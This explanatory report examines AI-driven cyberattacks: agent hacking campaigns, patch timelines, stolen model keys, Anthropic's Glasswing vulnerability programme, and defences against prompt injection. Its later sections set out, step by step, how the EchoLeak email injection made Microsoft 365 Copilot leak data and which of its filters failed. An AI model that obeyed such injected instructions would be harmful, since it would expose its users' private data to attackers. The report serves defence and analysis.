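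The most active hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and set them on online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Between 25 September and mid-October the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites. They succeeded at more than 100 companies, at an estimated cost of $5,000 in tokens. Using the round numbers:

- cost per attempt = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.17
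- chance of success = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3%
- cost per victim = $4.17 / 0.083 ≈ $50

*ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives similar figures from NorForge's report. Across the groups Fagerland studied, a task cost about $5 including failures, and about 10% of attacks succeeded. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $50 is an estimate. The estimate leaves out the hacker's time and any servers they rented.

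A successful break-in took about 23 hours. Few criminals would pay a person to spend a day on a site with an 8% chance of getting in, but at $4 an attempt the low success rate hardly matters. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* likewise argues that the campaign's economics were new, not the vulnerabilities it used. It also mentions an earlier Cairn campaign against as many as 100 companies in five days, which the firm Gambit Security reported in September.

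The agents also showed some skill. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel open to the internet, and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

The hacker seems to have combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, although Fagerland could not be sure. If he is right, Claude Code served only as the wrapper and DeepSeek's model made the decisions, so Claude's training to refuse such work would have made no difference.

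The harm is harder to establish than the number of break-ins. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took, if any. The farm-equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier's website. The campaign therefore provides real figures for the number of attempts and the chance of success in the expected-loss formula, but almost nothing on the loss per success. Another Cairn user whom Fagerland watched did steal a large amount of credit card data.

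| | GTG-1002 | exploit_agent | Cairn campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | November 2025 | November 2026 | October 2026 |
| Models | Claude | Several, commercial and local | Probably DeepSeek, run through Claude Code |
| Human role | A few interventions per attempt | None between patch and exploit | Brief instructions at the start |
| Targets | About 30 | Not disclosed | More than 1,200 |
| Break-ins | A small number | Not disclosed | More than 100 |
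| Found through | Anthropic's monitoring | An exposed server | Exposed control panels |

### Less time to install patches

The operator of an AI application has to keep the ordinary software around the model patched, and may have little time to do it. In late August 2026 attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, that together let an outsider run commands without logging in. Infobae reports that the security firm Huntress and other researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure an attacker hit hundreds of organisations, and went from a first foothold to control of the administrator's account within minutes. Greynoise, a firm that monitors internet traffic, thinks that this attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and the target list.

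To see what a few days are worth, take an invented firm that installs updates once every 30 days. A patch is equally likely to come out on any day of the cycle, and attacks start d days after it does. The average time for which the firm is open to attack is then:

average exposure in days = (30 − d)² / 60

| Attacks start after | Patches installed in time | Average exposure per patch |
|---|---|---|
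| 20 days | 67% | 1.7 days |
| 4 days | 13% | 11.3 days |
| 1 day | 3% | 14.0 days |

If a firm keeps patching monthly, its average exposure grows almost sevenfold when attacks start after 4 days instead of 20. A monthly schedule that used to be reasonable could now be negligent, at least for software that anyone can reach over the internet.

Defenders still have more time to respond to most flaws than they had with PaperCut's. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the firm VulnCheck found that half of all flaws have their first confirmed exploitation within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier. AI is only one possible cause of this drop. Google had already observed that Chinese espionage groups were sharing exploits more quickly, which shortened the gap between disclosure and mass attacks.

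Operators also have more patches to install. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled in 2026. This may improve security in the long run, since a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it. In the meantime, each patch gives a system like exploit_agent another pair of versions to compare, one with the flaw and one without.

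### More attempts against small targets

Small organisations used to be partly protected because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's day. At the Cairn campaign's prices, an attacker breaks even if the average victim is worth $50. A stolen customer list or a working password could easily be worth that, so a two-person company with a customer-service chatbot is now worth attacking.

OKDIARIO reports that the security company Kaspersky also found attackers using CyberStrikeAI, another open-source tool, against schools and colleges in Africa and Latin America. The attackers established themselves in about two minutes and took over the network in three to four days. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that attackers used Cairn against organisations in sectors including US aerospace.

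### Theft of model access

GTIG called the price of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, Help Net Security reported in September. Some attackers avoid this cost by LLMjacking, which means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Operators of AI applications are obvious victims because they must hold a key to a model for their products to work.

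SecurityBrief describes an attacker who entered a company's cloud account with an access token left exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The attacker switched on the company's AI services, started more machines and asked for a larger quota of graphics hardware. Attackers also collect such credentials in bulk. GTIG found a server with a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services.

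Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totaled $1 million in the worst. $100,000 would pay for 20 campaigns the size of the Cairn campaign. Thieves also resell access through underground shops that GTIG calls LLM Mixers, at advertised prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to TechRadar.

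An operator can limit the loss from a stolen key with a spending cap, but once the thieves use up the cap, the operator's own customers can't use the product either, so it is better to keep the key out of reach. An operator who publishes a key by mistake has usually been negligent, and the failure also becomes adversarial when a thief uses the key. Cyber capability matters mainly because agents can search for exposed keys constantly. OKDIARIO mentions a Microsoft finding that five minutes passed between a key being left exposed and its theft, which is too short for most people to notice their mistake.

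### What the zero-day counts show

Google also counts zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. Much of the coverage of AI attacks has cited these counts. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the yearly totals as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The monthly average rose from about 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with a peak of 22 in August.

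August accounts for much of the rise. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the total is about 88 zero-days, and the other seven months averaged between 9 and 10. That is higher than in 2025, but not dramatically. August's count is hard to explain by chance. If zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 37 years. But zero-days are not independent, because one attack can use several. The PaperCut attackers used two that month.

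The counts also don't show how attackers found the flaws. They could rise because attackers have better models, because a few espionage groups are busy, or because defenders have become better at noticing attacks. Google warns that its figures may not include every zero-day and may change as investigators discover past incidents. Its September analysis, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. That may well be true, but the monthly counts alone can't establish it.

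Investigators need evidence from the exploit itself to attribute a particular zero-day to AI. In May 2026, GTIG reported for the first time a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. According to the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. Most investigations will not find such clear evidence, and an attacker can delete such comments.

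### How much skill attackers still need

The criminals behind that exploit planned to use it on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in how they implemented it probably interfered with the plan. Such errors are common. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of non-working exploits, probably written by AI, appeared online. They still harmed defenders, who had to check each one.

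An expert can tell a working exploit from a plausible imitation and knows what to try when the first attempt fails. Costello thinks well-funded state groups will keep their advantage in long, sophisticated operations, while AI makes attacks easier for ordinary criminals. The Cairn campaign fits his view, since its short instructions were enough to compromise about one online shop in twelve.

VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of only 14, or 1.3%. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, they were no more or less likely to be exploited than other flaws. The Next Web quotes VulnCheck as calling AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

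This is good evidence that not every flaw found by AI leads to an attack. It is less relevant to exploit_agent, which can use any patched flaw regardless of who found it. Attackers also have no reason to disclose that AI helped them find a flaw, so a count of AI discoveries probably consists mostly of defenders' work. The data also end in June, before PaperCut and the Cairn campaign.

Defenders' best advantage at present is that attackers' tools are noisy. GTIG observes that they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. In Google's statement on the GTIG report, GTIG's chief analyst John Hultquist said that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, only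 faster and on a larger scale. Patching quickly and having someone monitor alerts therefore still help a great deal.

The noise may also reflect which attackers get caught. Researchers found both exploit_agent and the Cairn campaign because the operators had left their own systems open to the internet. A careful attacker with the same tools would be less likely to appear in these reports. GTIG also expects the tools to become stealthier.

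## Claude Mythos Preview and the use of hacking ability for defence

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also help defenders find and fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which soon became the first model to finish The Last Ones. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic did not make the model generally available. Instead, it let selected organisations use the model to search their own software and open-source code for vulnerabilities, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

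### Why Anthropic restricted the model

In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers of both projects have fixed the flaws.

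Anthropic's researchers worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. This ability was one of the researchers' main reasons for the restricted release. A list of flaws is of limited use to a criminal who can't write exploits, and people who can write them used to be scarce.

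The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. According to CyberScoop, it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. AISI's tests suggest that Mythos Preview did have a lead in hacking when it came out, but that GPT-5.5 was about level within weeks. Mozilla's experience also counts against his claim, at least when Mythos Preview is compared with Anthropic's other models. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox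 browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. It may have searched harder the second time, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### From discovery to installation

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, CVE-2026-5194, was in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), outlines it. wolfSSL checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge one and host a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

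AI has sped up discovery the most. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark of vulnerability finding, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real. Under Anthropic's usual procedure, its own staff or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The model helps by supplying an exploit the reviewer can run. The reviewer still has to judge whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, and Anthropic says this human review limits how fast the process can go.

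Disclosure means sending the report privately to the maintainers. The industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The delay is meant to give users time to update.

The maintainers then write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else and release it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Models can draft patches, with mixed results. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, the widely used data-transfer program Stenberg leads. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

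wolfSSL's maintainers had patched their flaw by 22 May. A device is only safe, however, once its manufacturer has built the new version of wolfSSL into an update and the owner has installed it. AI does little to speed this up for a router that its owner has forgotten about. Attackers, on the other hand, can start building an exploit as soon as the patch is public, as exploit_agent does.

The steps go much faster when one organisation owns the code. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through a product called Claude Security. Because they were fixing their own code, they did not have to contact volunteers or wait for them. SecurityWeek reports that a person still has to approve each fix.

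### What the programme has found and fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This is the largest figure and the hardest to check, because it comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, who did the verification themselves. Anthropic expects the programme's true impact to be at least five times higher, but this is a guess about organisations that the survey did not cover, and they may have found less.

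Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are better documented, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with a count for each step. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from Anthropic's dashboard at the time.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
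| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

A model flagged the 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It warns that these may include false positives.

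The 94.2% includes real bugs that someone else had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

The 45 curl reports show how much depends on the definition. Anthropic had rated one of them as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Curl's maintainers reached these verdicts:

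| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the dashboard's 94.2%, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He adds that curl had recently tightened its own criteria for a vulnerability. The 11% can't be applied to the whole programme, because Anthropic has its outside firms concentrate on findings that look serious, and none of the curl findings looked serious. A separate check of the same scanner produced better results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that outside testers examined 97 findings and judged that 85 met the criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates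 and one was invalid.

Claude also overrates how serious its findings are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, is the programme's most persistent critic. His November analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 217 fixes instead of 629. He took that figure from the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. Anthropic reveals a finding's details there only after the disclosure period ends, which probably explains part of the gap. Garrity's own records also suggest that 217 is too low, since he has traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic. His stronger point is that the models are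 finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them, whichever count of fixes is right.

Anthropic's figures show that models are adding candidate findings faster than maintainers are patching them. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings in early September, by Garrity's account, and 629 on 2 November. That is 208 more patches in about eight weeks, or just under four a day. Over the same period the models added 11,813 candidates, about 57 for every patch. At four patches a day, maintainers would need roughly three years to fix the 4,458 unpatched findings they had already received. Some of those don't need a fix, and Anthropic says it misses some patches, so three years is likely too pessimistic, but the backlog would still be growing even if the true figure were one year.

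Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. The credits pay for model use, which helps with drafting and testing patches, but they don't directly pay maintainers for their time.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

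A 2025 survey by Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter and colleagues, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, concluded that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so defenders have to deal with all of them. Fixes also take a long time to reach the machines that need them. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a defender's mistake can take down a working system.

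The first argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a program has 200 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. If n flaws remain unfixed:

chance that the attacker finds at least one = 1 − 0.98^n

| Share of flaws fixed | Flaws left | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 98% |
| Half | 100 | 87% |
| 90% | 20 | 33% |
| 99% | 2 | 4% |

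Fixing half the flaws barely helps, and most of the benefit comes near the end. Attackers could therefore gain more at first and defenders more later. A repaired flaw normally stays repaired, so a defender who keeps going can reach the bottom rows, as long as programmers don't add new flaws as quickly as they remove old ones.

The example treats the attacker's search as random, but people with similar models tend to find similar flaws. VulnCheck counted two findings marked as duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Some of these may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but Garrity had also found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. If attackers find the same flaws as defenders, each repair is worth more than the table shows, because it removes a flaw that an attacker was likely to find next. The overlap also makes it dangerous to leave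 thousands of findings in a queue.

Defenders can also protect against flaws nobody has found. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a project in which Anthropic used Claude to look for code that was needlessly exposed to strangers. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature, even though it was off by default. The fix in version 10.6 cut off their access to about 20% of the code, so any undiscovered flaws in that 20% are now much harder to exploit. This seems a better use of a capable model than finding more minor bugs.

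Companies that keep their source code private have an advantage over attackers. Their staff can give a model the full code, while an attacker has to work from the finished program or probe it over the network. Open-source projects lack this advantage because attackers can read their code too. Most commercial products contain open-source libraries, so even a careful company depends partly on volunteers who may be months behind on fixing vulnerabilities.

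Defenders had Claude Mythos Preview four months before the release of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at writing browser exploits. That head start was long enough for Mozilla, which has paid engineers and a browser that can update itself, but far too short for most open-source projects. By early September, about five months after the launch, maintainers had patched 421 of the 26,153 candidate vulnerabilities from the open-source scans.

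The evidence also supports the claim that failure is cheap for attackers. The agents in the Cairn campaign failed more than nine times in ten, at about $4 an attempt. Failure can do more harm to defenders. The curl report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Curl's maintainers caught the mistake because they read every report, but reading 45 of them took days.

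Garrity reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs he traced to Anthropic. One, in the publishing platform Ghost, let people read a site's database without logging in. He takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that the repairs came in time, because a flaw that users patch before attackers notice it will never appear in his count of exploited flaws. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on how many of the flaws attackers tried to use after the patches came out, which no one has published.

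On balance, the survey's short-term prediction has held up for open-source software and for anyone who installs updates slowly. Defenders are probably ahead where one organisation writes the code, has the resources to fix it quickly and controls the updates, as with browsers and large cloud services. Most operators of AI applications depend on software of both kinds.

### Restricted access as a policy

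Anthropic has kept the policy and made it more detailed. In October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers of access. CNA reports that the Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to incidents. The Red Team tier adds authorised test attacks and is open only to organisations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic vets the members of this group together with the US government.

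OpenAI's version is based on the risk levels in the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is "High" in cyber if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way a model can qualify as "Critical" is by being able to find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

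OpenAI first treated a new model as High in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. By May it was offering defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through a programme called Daybreak (The Hacker News, 2026). On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to selected customers, but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's approach lets customers use a better model for ordinary work, but a customer who gets past the refusals could reach abilities that Anthropic's customers never had access to. The Zero Energy results, which AISI obtained with the safeguards off, give an idea of those abilities.

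A developer can also share a model's findings without sharing the model. Since August, Claude Security has used Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, for its scans. The customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't give the model other instructions. This suits a small firm that would never qualify as a Glasswing partner. The developer still needs to check customers, since a list of flaws in someone else's code is useful to an attacker too.

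Restricted access mainly protects against people who need a particular company's model to attack. It does nothing to stop attacks that use rival models. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, which is a fair guide to how long the protection lasts.

A delay of this length helps only if people use it to install fixes. A company that runs an AI assistant gains nothing from Glasswing if a partner fixes a flaw in May but the company doesn't install the update until December. Restriction also keeps the best tool from defenders who don't qualify. The policy therefore seems justified for a model that is clearly ahead of what attackers can get, and harder to justify once an open-weight model has caught up.

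### Which weaknesses of AI applications this reaches

An AI application contains a lot of ordinary software, which Glasswing helps secure. The published findings include flaws in the Linux kernel, the web server nginx and the database PostgreSQL, any of which an assistant might run on. Two other flaws were in runc and Firecracker, which developers use to isolate programs from the rest of a machine. An agent's sandbox may depend on one of these tools, so these repairs make it harder for a hijacked or straying agent to escape.

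Most of the findings are familiar programming mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or failing to check who is logged in. The flaw in Ghost was an SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent.

Prompt injection can't be patched like a software bug. The weakness is in how a language model reads text, so there is no faulty line of code for Mythos Preview to find or a maintainer to correct. A scan can find a bug in the tool that opens an assistant's emails. It could also reveal that the assistant has permission to send files anywhere, which the operator could then remove. But even if all its libraries are up to date, an assistant can still follow an attacker's instructions.

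## How an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee a single email. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in May and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. The fix closed the route the data took out, but Copilot's model still can't reliably tell an instruction from text it is only supposed to read.

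### From the inbox to the attacker's server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, retrieval software searches the mailbox, files and Teams chats that the employee can open, and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account of how an attacker could exploit this. In outline:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like routine instructions to a colleague.
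2. The employee later asks Copilot about some everyday topic. The search software judges the email relevant and adds it to the input, next to internal documents. The researchers had written the email to match many different questions.
3. The model treats the email's text as instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer.
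4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request delivers the information to the attacker's server.

Suppose Tom, who works in finance, asks Copilot about a planned merger and then, in the same chat, about parental leave. The attacker's email matches the second question, and the model's input still includes the first. By the time Tom sees an answer about leave with what looks like a broken image below it, his browser has already sent the merger plans to the attacker.

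Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because Tom doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though he does have to ask Copilot a question. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans emails in the background, which would make even the question unnecessary, but Ravia's account is first-hand and more detailed. The difference is small for someone who uses Copilot every day.

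Microsoft had anticipated most of these steps. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, go through the safeguards that should have stopped the attack:

| Step | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | A classifier trained to spot prompt injection | The email seemed to address a person |
| The email joins internal documents in the input | None that kept the two apart | |
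| The model writes an external address into its answer | A filter that removed external links | The filter missed an alternative way of writing links and images |
| The browser loads the image | A list of sites that images may come from | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses |
| Tom reads the answer | References to the sources used | Copilot left out the email |

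These safeguards did make the attack harder. Aim's first working version needed the employee to click a link, and another needed them to accept an invitation to a stranger's website. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that the team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked.

Humans supplied all the hacking skill in EchoLeak. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which only had to follow instructions well, and Ravia notes that a model good enough for office work is also good at following an attacker's complicated requests. A model with more cyber capability would mainly have helped the attacker find the gaps in the filter and the list sooner. It would have added less to the damage, because Copilot could read files but couldn't send email on its own.

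### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found related problems in May, and took far longer than usual to finish. He thought this was partly because the flaw was so new that Aim had to explain it to the Microsoft teams involved.

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes embedded images and the previously overlooked kind of link from external content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers ways to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's answers. Reddy and Gujral relied on public documents and ran no tests, so their account of the fix is second-hand.

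Nobody appears to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft ruled out exploitation in the wild in its advisory. Gruss made the weaker claim to Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of anyone targeting a customer. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but its statement to Goldman doesn't explain how it checked. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such attacks can work, but we can't tell from it how often people attempt them.

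In June 2026, after Microsoft's earlier fix, the security firm Varonis disclosed another way to steal data through Copilot. The attack, called SearchLeak, combined three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reports that an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files if an employee clicked one link to a genuine microsoft.com address. Microsoft has fixed these flaws too.

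### One stream of text

The official records describe both attacks as if they were ordinary software bugs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cyber security institute, classes EchoLeak as command injection, which is closely related to SQL injection. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* attributes SearchLeak to a failure to neutralise "special elements used in a command". This wording suits SQL, where a stray quotation mark can end a piece of data and begin a command, so a program can look for the mark and neutralise it. English has no special characters that turn a sentence into an instruction, so a program has no equivalent mark to look for.

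SQL also has a more reliable fix, the parameterised query, which keeps the user's input separate from the query. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname with the query "find the orders for ___". If a visitor types a command to delete every order, the database searches for that text as a surname and finds no match, instead of running the command.

A language model's input has no such gap. A developer can add a sentence telling the model not to obey emails, but that sentence is part of the same text as Tom's question and the attacker's email, and a suitably worded email can still get the model to obey it.

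Developers can still make injection attacks less likely to succeed. Microsoft (2025) calls defences that do this probabilistic, and describes one named Spotlighting, which labels outside text in one of three ways. The developer can put random markers before and after the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it in a form that the model can read but that looks nothing like a normal request. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but nobody has found one that detects every injection.

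A filter that catches most attacks protects less than its catch rate suggests, because attackers can try again. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each email, independent of the others, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attack can be reworded in endless ways.

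He suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. They can't make a model do this reliably, so he advises against using one where the remaining risk would be intolerable. He also recalls that SQL injection appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after years of breaches led to safer defaults. Those defaults relied on a complete fix, which prompt injection lacks. This gives some reason to expect a slower recovery, although developers can learn from the earlier experience.

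### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, a developer can still limit what happens next. On the day of the disclosure Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended version of thefts already seen in a dozen products. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), published five days later, sets out what makes them possible:

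- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An application with all three abilities lets an attacker steal the data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Copilot had the employee's files, received email from strangers, and could get a browser to contact outside servers. Willison observes that companies nearly always respond by blocking the route for sending data out, as Microsoft did. This is probably because customers buy an assistant for the first two abilities and hardly notice the third.

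Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers a hijacked agent that deletes files without sending anything out.

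Each way of applying the rule to Copilot has a price:

| Property to remove | Change to Copilot | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Use outside emails only when the employee asks for them | Answers that draw on what clients and suppliers wrote |
| Private data | Keep company files out of its reach | Most of the reason for buying it |
| External communication | Block outside links and images | Some pictures and useful links |

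Blocking external communication is the least disruptive option, but the developer has to find every way data can leave. A designer going through Meta's list could reasonably have concluded that Copilot lacked the third property and passed, because Copilot could draft an email but the user had to send it. Yet loading an image was enough to break the rule, though it doesn't look like communication. The same uncertainty affects Reddy and Gujral's ranking of defences. They credit strict limits on image sources with blocking this type of attack, but Microsoft had such limits, and the attack got around them through one permitted service.

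An agent can change its properties during a task. Meta's example is an agent that first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Such an agent could research a supplier online and then compare the results with confidential contracts, as long as it didn't need to email the supplier afterwards.

Human approval is the weakest way to satisfy the rule. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that some background tasks run when nobody is available to approve them. Approval would also have been hard to use against EchoLeak, since few people would want to approve every image in an answer.

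### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stricter approach is to build the application so that untrusted text never influences which actions it takes. One of the first major publications on this approach, according to David C, is *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It presents CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

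Priya's assistant, which she asked to read the morning's mail and set up a meeting with anyone who wants one, would work like this:

1. The first model sees Priya's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: fetch the emails, find out whether each sender wants a meeting and when, and send those senders an invitation.
2. A second model reads the emails. It has no tools and can only fill in the answers that the program asks for, such as "yes" and "Tuesday at 3".
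3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks this against fixed rules before it uses a tool.

An email that tells the assistant to forward the payroll file may well fool the second model, but the program has no step that forwards files. The sender can at most get a meeting with Priya, which she had agreed to.

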